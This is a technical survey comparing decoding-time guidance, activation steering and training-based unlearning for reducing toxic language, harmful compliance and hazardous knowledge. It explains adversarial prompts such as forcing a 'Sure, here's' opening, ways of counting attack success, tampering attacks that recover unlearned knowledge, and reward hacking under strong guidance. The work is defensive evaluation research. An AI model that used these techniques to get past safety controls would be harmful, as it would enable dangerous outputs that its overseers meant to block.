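# Removing harmful behavior from language models: decoding-time guidance, activation steering and training compared

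## What the three kinds of control are and what counts as removal

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, most of it from the web, and it learns to reproduce whatever they contain, from grammar and arithmetic to slurs, threats and instructions for making weapons. Developers can make harmful output rarer in three ways. They can change how the program picks each next word (decoding-time guidance), change the numbers it computes before that (activation steering), or change the stored numbers it learned in training (training-time control). Making harmful output rarer doesn't necessarily remove the model's ability to produce it, and papers on the subject often fail to distinguish the two.

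### One prompt through a model

Take the prompt "The man at the counter was a complete". The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. From there on the model is a stack of layers, each of which adds something to those vectors, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "complete" comes to reflect the man and the counter. A feed-forward block then transforms the result at each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write a layer's work as a plain sum:

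h (new) = h (old) + attention update + feed-forward update

The vectors h are the model's activations. They exist only while the model processes this prompt, and a different prompt produces different ones. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that compute the updates. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, "idiot" with a logit of 3, "gentleman" with 2 and "stranger" with 1, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

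A decoding rule then chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and other rules draw one at random. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.9, "stranger" drops out of the example because the other two already add up to 91%. A temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one.

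### Where control can act

Decoding-time guidance changes the logits or probabilities of the next token without changing the model's weights or activations. For example, subtracting 3 from the logit of "idiot" lowers its probability from 67% to 9%. Deciding which tokens to penalize is hard. Many methods use a discriminator for this, which is a model that estimates how likely a text is to have an attribute such as toxicity.

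Activation steering acts earlier than decoding-time guidance. It adds a vector to the hidden state h in some layer, or subtracts one, which changes the logits because every later layer computes from the altered h. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction between changing hidden states and changing output probabilities, and classes both as control during generation. Training-time control happens before the model receives the prompt. Fine-tuning, preference training, unlearning or a filtered training set gives the model different weights, so the same prompt produces different activations and logits.

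The categories overlap in places. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses gradients from a discriminator to alter hidden states, which makes it look like steering. But Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) classed it as a decoding method in *RealToxicityPrompts* because they sorted methods by whether the weights changed. Wang and colleagues group ROME, which rewrites weights to alter a stored fact, with steering vectors. They also count prompting as a separate kind of control, since instructions in the input can change behavior too. Removal is best judged by the weights, because a decoding rule or a steering vector is extra code running beside a base model that still has every ability it had before.

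### Toxic language, harmful compliance and hazardous knowledge

"Harmful behavior" can mean at least three things, and a method that works on one may do nothing for another.

Toxic language is a matter of wording. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, define it in the usual way, as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Harmful compliance is real help with a request that the model should refuse, so judging it requires looking at both the request and the response. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs its automated judge to count a response as an answer even if it opens with a disclaimer before giving the harmful content. Hazardous knowledge is what the model can answer correctly about dangerous subjects, regardless of its tone. The usual measure is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions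 on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a stand-in for dangerous expertise.

Toxic language, compliance with harmful requests and hazardous knowledge are different things, and removing one can leave the others in place. A polite guide to growing a pathogen contains no toxic words, so a decoding rule that makes slurs less likely would not block it. A model trained to refuse requests for that guide may still correctly answer the multiple-choice questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. A model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still insult people. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, train separate controls for cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity, then test how well each carries over to the others. Many studies are less careful. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, describe a pattern in which researchers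 ask a question about language model safety, answer it with a toxicity score and never mention that the two differ.

The boundary of hazardous knowledge is also hard to draw. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must "forget" bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry. Someone has to make that choice, and each option requires a different test.

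### Measuring toxicity

The standard dataset for toxic language is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a classifier from the Google unit Jigsaw. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as a prompt for the model to continue. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts are toxic themselves. The others test whether a harmless opening can lead to a toxic continuation.

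For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores each one for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher.

In an invented example with two prompts, 24 continuations of prompt A score 0.05 and one scores 0.80, while all 25 continuations of prompt B score 0.40. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of the two maxima, 0.80 and 0.40, which is 0.60. Toxicity probability is 50%, since only A has a continuation above the toxicity threshold. Yet the average score on A is 0.08, far below the 0.40 on B. Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so a model that rarely fails can still score badly. If each continuation has an independent 4% chance of being toxic, 64% of prompts will produce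 at least one toxic continuation.

A score of 0.7 means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic than a score of 0.5 does, but the text is not necessarily more toxic, as Welbl and colleagues point out. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the classifier's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to score new text with it.

### Measuring resistance to adversarial prompts

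An adversarial prompt is an input written or optimized to make a model produce what its controls should prevent. It may place a harmful request inside a story, or tell the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with under a given attack. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response counts as complying.

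This rate depends on how it is measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that it counts the requests that succeed, so it depends on how many tries each request gets. They found a published comparison that gave one attack the best of 392 responses per request and its rival a single response. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time on one try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. The rate also depends on the judge. In their worked example, two systems each comply half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of responses from each. But it undercounts compliance for one system and overcounts it for the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

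A yes-or-no verdict also gives full marks to a useless answer. The benchmark in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) instead grades how much useful information the response contains. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is scored as 1 or 0. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the evaluator rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A response that complies but gets 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5.

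### Measuring what control costs

Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. It is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so a model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Researchers may run the controlled model on human writing to see whether it predicts the text less well than it did before control was applied. The base model of Welbl and colleagues has an average loss of 2.40 per token on held-out web text, which is a perplexity of about 11. Researchers may also have a separate model score the text that the controlled model generates, and treat high perplexity as a sign of poor fluency. Dull, repetitive text is easy to predict, so low perplexity is weak evidence of good writing.

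Most studies measure general ability with standard benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across school and professional subjects), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). Scores on these can stay level while a model starts refusing harmless requests that look harmful, because none of them tests for this over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability of a refusal given a harmless prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability of unsafe output given a toxic one. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on harmful compliance and 100% on over-refusal, so neither rate is very informative alone. XSTest, one of the benchmarks used in the paper, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench collects borderline requests, such as one for help with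 a website on debatable topics and freedom of speech.

### Suppression, removal and recovery tests

Suppressing a behavior makes it rare in ordinary use, while removing it means that it can't easily be brought back. An ability that no longer appears in the model's output but can still return is latent, and a recovery test is an attempt to bring it back.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, try to recover unlearned knowledge with three kinds of attack, which change a model's inputs, activations or weights. They measure how much each attack raises accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, drops to 27% after unlearning, and climbs to 60% after a little further training. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so after unlearning the model appeared to have lost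 the knowledge when it had not. Che and colleagues also compute an "unlearning score" by subtracting the fall in general ability from the fall in WMDP accuracy, then dividing by the fall that would bring WMDP accuracy down to guessing. A perfect result is 1 and an unchanged model gets 0. They compute the score before any attack, so a high score doesn't show whether an attack could recover the knowledge.

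Yoon and colleagues set a stricter standard for unlearning. It starts from a precise list of training documents and succeeds if the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without them. Refusal training, steering and output filters do not meet this standard, however much they change the output. Lower WMDP accuracy does not show that a model meets it either, because the benchmark does not specify which documents to delete. Most researchers use "unlearning" more loosely, for any training meant to remove specific knowledge or behavior from a model. The looser use is practical, because retraining a large model just for comparison is expensive and no list of documents corresponds to a behavior such as "helps with bombs".

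The strict standard is still useful for interpreting results. A model that never read the documents might answer some of the questions from general knowledge, so the lowest score is not always the best. The standard also helps in judging relearning, the recovery of knowledge through further training, since that training may have taught the subject afresh. If a model that never knew the subject learned it as fast from the same examples, the recovery would be no evidence that anything had survived. Che and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including benign fine-tuning, here on Wikipedia text, which teaches little of the missing biology.

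There are intermediate states between suppressing a behavior in the output and deleting it from the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks behavioral suppression as the lowest level of removal. At a higher level, the knowledge in the model's internal representations is weakened, but partial recovery may still be possible. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) adds the condition that a recovered detector must distinguish inputs with the attribute from inputs without it, so raising the output alone proves nothing. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) restores the features of a "forgotten" class in a middle layer of image classifiers and checks whether the later layers recognize the class again. One could object that recognition shows only that the later layers are intact.

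A method's aim does not determine its effect. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods into those intended for removal and those intended for suppression, then ask whether the removal methods actually remove anything.

### Who can do what

How much of this matters depends on who is trying to get the harmful output.

A user who only sends prompts can reword a request, translate it, or send it a thousand times. Everything the provider runs around the model stays on, so any of the three kinds of control might withstand these attempts. Reliable here means harmful output stays rare across many tries, including attacks the developer did not foresee. Testing can't fully establish this because, as Che and colleagues note, the worst behavior testers find through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst that exists.

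A customer of a fine-tuning service changes the model's weights by sending in training examples, without having a copy of the weights. The provider can keep using its decoding rule or steering vector, but it derived the vector from the old weights, so the vector may fit the new ones less well. Many of these customers mean no harm and just want a model that suits their business. For them and the provider, a reliable control must survive further training, which is why Guan and colleagues test each method again after fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

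Someone who holds the weights, because the developer published them or a thief leaked them, can leave out the decoding rule and the steering vector. That leaves only the changes to the weights, which this person can try to undo by training the model further, pruning the network or editing its activations. Against such a person, a method is reliable only if it removes the behavior, or at least makes recovering it so much work that few would try. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction by purpose, with removal sometimes required by a data-protection law and suppression enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Suppression is also often enough for a company that offers its model only through an interface, as long as nobody steals the weights.

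## Decoding-time guidance: how it works and where theory says it fails

Decoding-time guidance needs a way to decide which tokens to make less likely. A list of banned words would miss threats that contain no swear words, so most methods use a discriminator or some other scoring model to rate each candidate for the next token. The scoring model is often much smaller than the base model. How well these methods work depends mostly on how good the ratings are.

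### Reweighting the next token

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021), in *GeDi*, write the basic rule like this:

P(token | text, attribute) ∝ P(token | text) × P(attribute | text + token)^strength

Here the attribute is "non-toxic". P(token | text) is the base model's probability for the token. P(attribute | text + token) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text will be non-toxic if this token comes next. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the new probabilities add up to 1. A strength of 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, and a strength above 1 amplifies the effect of the discriminator's estimate.

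At a strength of 1 this is Bayes' rule. Each step multiplies the base probability by P(attribute | text + token) and divides it by P(attribute | text). Over a whole text, the numerator of each step cancels the denominator of the next, which leaves

P(whole text | attribute) = P(whole text) × P(attribute | whole text) / P(attribute)

With a perfect discriminator, the guided model would write exactly what the base model writes, minus the toxic texts. Generating complete texts and discarding the toxic ones would give the same result, but this is slow when acceptable texts are rare. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the computation needed for this can grow exponentially with text length in cases where token-by-token guidance still takes little. But exact guidance requires an average over every possible continuation, which is usually impossible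 to compute, so all practical methods estimate it.

### GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

GeDi takes its estimate from a class-conditional language model, which can predict the next token of either toxic or non-toxic text depending on a code at the start. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classification. If both classes are equally common,

P(non-toxic | text) = P(text | non-toxic) / [P(text | non-toxic) + P(text | toxic)]

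Krause and colleagues illustrate this with positive and negative film reviews and the text "The party was". "Amazing" has a probability of 0.09 in the positive class and 0.01 in the negative class, so it scores 0.9. "Cinematic" has a probability of 0.2 in both and scores 0.5, which cancels out the model's tendency to write about films. At each step, an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for every token in the vocabulary, while GeDi needs two runs, one for each class.

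The formula works poorly on long texts because it multiplies the probabilities of all tokens so far. Suppose each token was 1.2 times as likely in non-toxic text as in toxic text. After 100 tokens, the odds are about 80 million to 1 that the text is non-toxic. A candidate for the next token that is ten times as likely in toxic text lowers them only to 8 million to 1, so every candidate still scores almost exactly 1 and the scores give no guidance. Krause and colleagues take the t-th root of each class's probability, where t is the number of tokens. This brings the odds back into a usable range but also shrinks the effect of each candidate. A tenfold difference changes the odds tenfold at the first token but by only about 2% at the hundredth, so the method needs a high guidance strength to compensate.

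Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, train a classifier to make the estimate directly. They cut each labeled text at every position and give each piece the label of the whole, so the classifier learns to predict the label of the finished text from an unfinished one. In one example, they guide a model toward a list of words about space, and it writes "mysterious ship". "Ship" is not on the list, but the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which is. The same method should make a harmless word less likely if an insult usually follows it, but Yang and Klein tested poetry, topics and formality, not toxicity. They keep the strength at 1 because any other value departs from Bayes' rule.

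DExperts has no classifier at all. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tune one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. This is the expert. The anti-expert is another copy, fine-tuned on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step,

new logits = base logits + strength × (expert logits − anti-expert logits)

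Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula multiplies each base probability by (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^strength. Take the text "My new neighbor is a", three candidates, and a strength of 2, which Liu and colleagues chose after weighing toxicity against fluency:

| Token | Base probability | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Ratio squared | Product | New probability |
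|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| saint | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| moron | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| plumber | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The insult almost disappears. But "plumber" also loses half its probability, even though the expert and the anti-expert assign it the same probability, because "saint" has become more likely and the probabilities must sum to 1. At a strength of 4, the probability of "plumber" would fall to about 0.01.

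GeDi uses Bayes' rule to turn the same ratios into scores of 0.67, 0.2 and 0.5, which give new probabilities of 0.84, 0.06 and 0.10. The change is milder because a probability can't exceed 1, while a ratio has no upper limit. Liu and colleagues report in *DExperts* that combining the models' probabilities directly steered text more effectively than using them to estimate a text's class.

The expert also cancels out the features that distinguish online comments from other writing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, the output became less fluent and less varied.

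### PPLM and SASA

PPLM and SASA are borderline cases between decoding-time guidance and activation steering. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) changes the vectors that the base model stores for earlier tokens and reuses for later ones. For each new token, PPLM computes the direction in which a small change to these vectors would most increase the discriminator's score (the gradient). It takes 3 to 10 steps in that direction, runs the model again from the altered vectors and samples a token. This is activation steering without a fixed steering vector, but because a discriminator guides every token, PPLM shares the weaknesses of the methods above.

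Dathathri and colleagues found that without restraint PPLM soon produces "fooling examples", unrealistic text that scores well with the discriminator. To limit this, they penalize moving away from the base model's probabilities and mix the altered probabilities with the original ones before sampling.

SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling) is decoding-time guidance because it uses the model's activations but changes only the token probabilities. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) run toxic and non-toxic texts through the base model and fit a linear boundary between the two groups of hidden states. For each candidate token, SASA measures how far the extended text would lie from the boundary, and on which side. It rescales these distances with a softmax, multiplies them by a strength parameter and adds them to the logits.

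In one example, the prompt is a string of insults ending in "I wish you", and SASA lowers the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003. Over 25 continuations, the chance that at least one begins with "die" would drop from 53% to 7%.

### Errors in the discriminator

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) point out in *ARM* that many classifiers learn from complete sentences but receive fragments during decoding. Like Yang and Klein, they train their model on partial texts, and they give longer ones more weight because the label of the finished text fits its first few words poorly.

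A discriminator can be useless if its scores lag even slightly behind the text. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the score for each candidate depends only on the text before that candidate. All candidates get the same score, so the output is exactly that of the unguided model. Real discriminators are rarely that bad, but a phrase may become recognizably harmful only after its decisive word, when it is too late to choose a different one.

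Small errors can also add up. In another of their constructed cases, the base model writes a, b and c at random and the goal is text without c. The discriminator is correct except that it overrates every text ending in a by a small percentage. With a 10% error, the guided model picks a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 tokens, it writes 5,238 a's on average instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. The text still never contains c, so a test for the unwanted attribute would not detect this distortion.

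Rohatgi and colleagues' analysis implies that errors do not grow with length in this way if the scores are wrong but consistent, meaning that they would be exactly right for some other attribute. The guided model then enforces that other attribute instead. For example, if a discriminator scores mentions of a minority group as toxic, guidance will make even harmless mentions rarer.

In theory, it's better to guide decoding by forecasting the finished response's score, but such forecasts are hard to learn. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Controlled Decoding, which learns to make them, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Controlled Decoding made the output worse with one scoring model and barely improved it with another, and doubling the training data didn't help. A cruder method called ARGS, which scores each partial response as if it were finished,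 did improve the same model's output. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the forecasts didn't carry over because the training prompts were too different from the test prompts.

### When every likely token is bad

Most of these methods choose only among the base model's likeliest tokens. FUDGE scores the top 200, and DExperts applies top-k or top-p filtering before it uses the expert and anti-expert. This restriction excludes very unlikely tokens, which often produce nonsense, and limits how many times a separate classifier must run, since it needs one run per candidate. But when all the likely tokens are bad, these methods can't choose a good one.

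Suppose two candidates remain, with base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the discriminator gives them a 2% and a 1% chance of ending in harmless text. The products are 0.012 and 0.004, and dividing each by their sum gives final probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The rule only compares candidates with each other, so these probabilities don't reflect that both candidates are almost certain to lead to harmful text. An attacker could create this situation with a prompt that makes the model begin with "Sure, here's". Yang and Klein name the 200-token limit as one reason FUDGE can't guarantee the attribute.

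One remedy is to avoid such dead ends early. Ko and colleagues' Rectification method estimates how likely a text is to reach a toxic outcome and uses that estimate to guide earlier choices. Another remedy is to backtrack. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, which sometimes erases the last token instead of adding one. It sets the odds of adding and erasing so that, in the long run, finished texts appear in the right proportions even if the intermediate scores are somewhat wrong, provided the score of the finished text is right. They tested VGB on tasks such as balancing brackets and writing Python test cases, so whether it reduces harmful text remains an open question.

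### Over-steering and reward hacking

Raising the strength looks like an easy way to make weak guidance work. Recent methods often use a reward model in place of a toxicity discriminator. It gives a response a score meant to reflect human preferences, and the rule becomes

P(response | prompt, guidance) ∝ P(response | prompt) × e^(strength × reward)

If the reward is the logarithm of P(attribute | response), this is the earlier rule again. (Preference training aims at the same formula by changing the weights.)

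Wang, Lin and colleagues distinguish two harms from guiding too strongly. Over-steering pushes the text so far from the base model that the text degenerates and even the reward falls. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse by another measure, so the problem can't be detected from the reward alone.

They demonstrated reward hacking with ARGS on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts at strengths from 0.5 to 2 and had GPT-4 compare 300 of them with the base model's answers. At 0.5 there was no sign of hacking. At higher strengths the average reward rose, but GPT-4 preferred the base model's answer more than 60% of the time. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but ARGS was not optimizing for its ratings.

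Capping the reward for each token at 5 or 2 lowered rewards but improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, hacking did not appear at any strength tested. The formula suggests this is because bounding the reward limits how much guidance can raise a response's probability. If the reward for a response must lie between 0 and B, guidance can make no response more than e^(strength × B) times as likely as before, which is a factor of about 55 when the strength and B are both 2.

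The same limit applies to useful changes. Suppose an adversarial prompt has raised the chance of a harmful response to 99.9%. Even if every harmful response gets a reward of 0 and every harmless one gets the maximum of 2, the chance of harm falls only to about 95%. Caps on individual tokens are less restrictive because small shifts can add up over a response, but the distortion can add up too.

A plain cap on the reward also erases differences between good responses. In one test of Controlled Decoding on Qwen3-8B, adding the cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that the best reward bounded between 0 and B gives B to responses whose original reward is above a threshold and 0 to those below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average original reward that the guided model achieves. A smoothed version of this rule reached an average reward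 of 3.37 in the same test. GPT-4 also rated its responses at least as good as those of the other guided methods in about two thirds of comparisons. These results mainly concern general response quality, so they are only indirect evidence on harmful output.

### Intervening only when needed

In the DExperts example, "plumber" lost probability although it was harmless. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing reweighting with a filter. A small classifier uses the base model's hidden state to estimate the value of a partial response, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe. The filter rejects tokens that would leave this value below a threshold and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If it rejected only "moron", "saint" would rise to 0.83 and "plumber" to 0.17, preserving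 the base model's five-to-one ratio, which DExperts raised to about twenty to one.

Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses would be safe, that the prompts are all alike in this respect, and that the threshold is 0.5. If the values are correct, at most half of the responses that ever fall below 0.5 would have ended safely. This group therefore has no more safe responses than unsafe ones, and there are only 100 unsafe ones in total. So the filter disturbs at most 100 of the 900 safe responses, or 11%. In general, for a threshold c and a share p of safe responses, the limit is

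c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

For prompts to which only 30% of responses are safe, a threshold of 0.5 gives a limit of 233%, which has no effect because it is above 100%. The guarantee is so most useful on ordinary prompts, where unnecessary interventions matter most. It does not limit how many harmful responses get through. With correct values, the filter never makes the model less safe on average, but a threshold of 0.5 guarantees only that every partial response the filter allows has at least a 50% chance of ending safely.

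Learned values are approximate, so Einbinder and colleagues adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe responses until the rate of unnecessary interventions meets a chosen target. This works if later prompts resemble those used for the adjustment, but adversarial prompts may not.

The filter was tested on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Its responses stayed closer to the base model's than those of ARGS and two reweighting methods, with a similar or better balance of safety and helpfulness. However, the same Llama model labeled the classifier's training data and judged the safety of the results, so the evaluation would miss any kind of harm that model fails to recognize.

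A filter should also tolerate errors better than reweighting, because an error matters only if it moves a value across the threshold, though this advantage can disappear when many values are close to the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the values and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding on three datasets at five noise levels, including no noise. The filter produced a higher share of harmless responses in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, the filter's share fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% at the highest noise level, compared with 76% for the base model. But this noise was random at every step, while a real classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar text.

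The filter can still fail to find an acceptable candidate. In practice, it draws a fixed number of candidates from the base model and accepts the first one that passes. If none passes, it uses the one with the highest value, however low that value is.

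## Activation steering: how it works and what it should cost

A decoding filter can only choose among the tokens that the base model makes likely. Activation steering changes the hidden states earlier in the computation, so it can make a harmless continuation likely when it otherwise wouldn't be. The simplest version takes almost no extra compute. But the model uses the same hidden states for everything else, so a change that makes it less toxic may also make it worse at law or programming.

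### Making and applying a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors from pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. To steer, they multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector it wrote a declaration of love. The effect depends on the layer. At the best layer, a wedding vector made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% without steering.

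Two prompts also differ in accidental ways, so most later methods average over many texts. The difference-in-means vector is the mean activation on texts that show a behavior minus the mean on texts that don't. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses 500 texts of each kind. Averaging cancels accidental differences but keeps all systematic ones, including those unrelated to the behavior.

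Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates, with a mean of (3, 1) on toxic texts and (1, 1) on non-toxic texts. The steering vector is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). If a new prompt produces the activation (2.5, 0.7), subtracting 0.75 of the vector gives

(2.5, 0.7) − 0.75 × (2, 0) = (1.0, 0.7)

The first coordinate is now at the non-toxic average, and the second is unchanged. (This still counts as steering by addition, with a negative strength.)

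The other common way to apply the vector is projection, which removes the activation's whole component along it. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write this as h − r(r·h), where r is the steering vector. The formula works only if r has length 1, so (2, 0) must first become (1, 0). The result is

(2.5, 0.7) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.7)

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so one already at the non-toxic average, (1, 1), would end up at (−0.5, 1). Projection has no strength to tune and sets the first coordinate to 0 for every text. Since the non-toxic average has a first coordinate of 1, projection also changes the activations of non-toxic text. And because it can only erase, it can't help a developer who wants more of a behavior, such as refusals.

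### Deciding where and when to steer

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a method for making models more truthful, uses probes (linear classifiers trained on activations) to look for the parts of a model that carry a behavior. A difference in means doesn't show which parts those are. As Turner and colleagues describe it, ITI finds the attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) whose activations differ between true and false statements, and steers only those. It can push activations at right angles to the probe's boundary instead of along the difference in means. Unlike a difference in means, a probe can give little weight to a coordinate that varies widely within both sets of texts. But even if a direction separates two sets of texts well, later layers may not use it to choose words.

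Steering every input can also ruin harmless text. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from the topic of bananas, an inoffensive stand-in for toxicity. Without steering, the model continued "Once upon a time" with an old man who lived in a forest. With a difference-in-means vector, it began to write about programming, although the prompt had nothing to do with bananas.

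Conditional methods try to steer only when necessary. One of them, CAST, makes a yes-or-no decision by checking how closely the hidden states resemble a stored pattern. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' own method, DSAS, instead scales the push for each token:

new activation = (1 − gate) × original + gate × steered

At each layer, a small classifier estimates how much the token's activation resembles those from unwanted texts, and its output, a number between 0 and 1, is the gate. In the two-coordinate example, a gate of 0.9 would move (2.5, 0.7) to (1.15, 0.7), while a gate of 0.1 would move (1, 1) only to (0.85, 1). With DSAS at twice the strength, the model again continued "Once upon a time" with a story about an old man.

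The gate needs little data (32 texts of each kind in these experiments), but it works only as well as its classifier. The classifier learned from averages over whole texts because individual tokens had no labels. An adversarial prompt might also disguise a harmful request well enough to keep the gate nearly closed.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of unnecessary steering by applying a toxicity-reducing vector while Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answered ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half raised it to 30.2, but steering the half that most needed it, judging by their activations, raised it only to 24.5. A third rule, CLABS, also considers recent tokens and steers more often when the text has kept drifting away from the intended behavior. It held perplexity to 23.9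 with the same budget of half the tokens. In separate tests that steered toward fear or sadness, CLABS achieved about 90% of the effect of steering every token while steering roughly half of them.

### Feedback across layers

A correction made in an early layer can partly wear off in later ones. PID steering, the method of Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, borrows a standard technique from engineering to deal with this. At each layer it measures the remaining gap between the average activations on wanted and unwanted texts, and sets the correction to

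P × current gap + I × sum of earlier gaps + D × change in the gap since the last layer

If the gap in three successive layers is 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and the weights on the P, I and D terms are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the correction at the third layer is 1.0 + 0.1 × 3.2 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 1.31. Ordinary steering has only the P term and would add 1.0. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove that the P term alone leaves a lasting gap if the layers keep reintroducing a difference. The I term counters this by adding a correction based on the sum of earlier gaps, and the D term reduces overshooting. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the gap settled above zero with the P term alone and close to zero with all three.

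These gaps are averages over a training set, and the vectors are fixed before the user types a prompt. PID steering therefore can't adjust to an unusual prompt, whereas CLABS reacts to the text as the model writes it. A smaller average gap doesn't necessarily mean less harmful output, although PID steering has also done well on automatic toxicity tests.

### Curved paths instead of one push

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts their distribution without changing its shape. If the activations for toxic texts ranged from 2 to 4 on the first coordinate and those for non-toxic texts from 0.5 to 1.5, subtracting 2 would put the toxic ones between 0 and 2, a range still twice as wide as the non-toxic one. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) replaces the uniform shift with a learned map from one distribution to another.

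Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to compute which way an activation should move, given the activation itself and a short description of the desired concept. Their method, FLAS, moves in several small steps and recomputes the direction after each:

next h = h + (T / N) × direction(h, time, concept)

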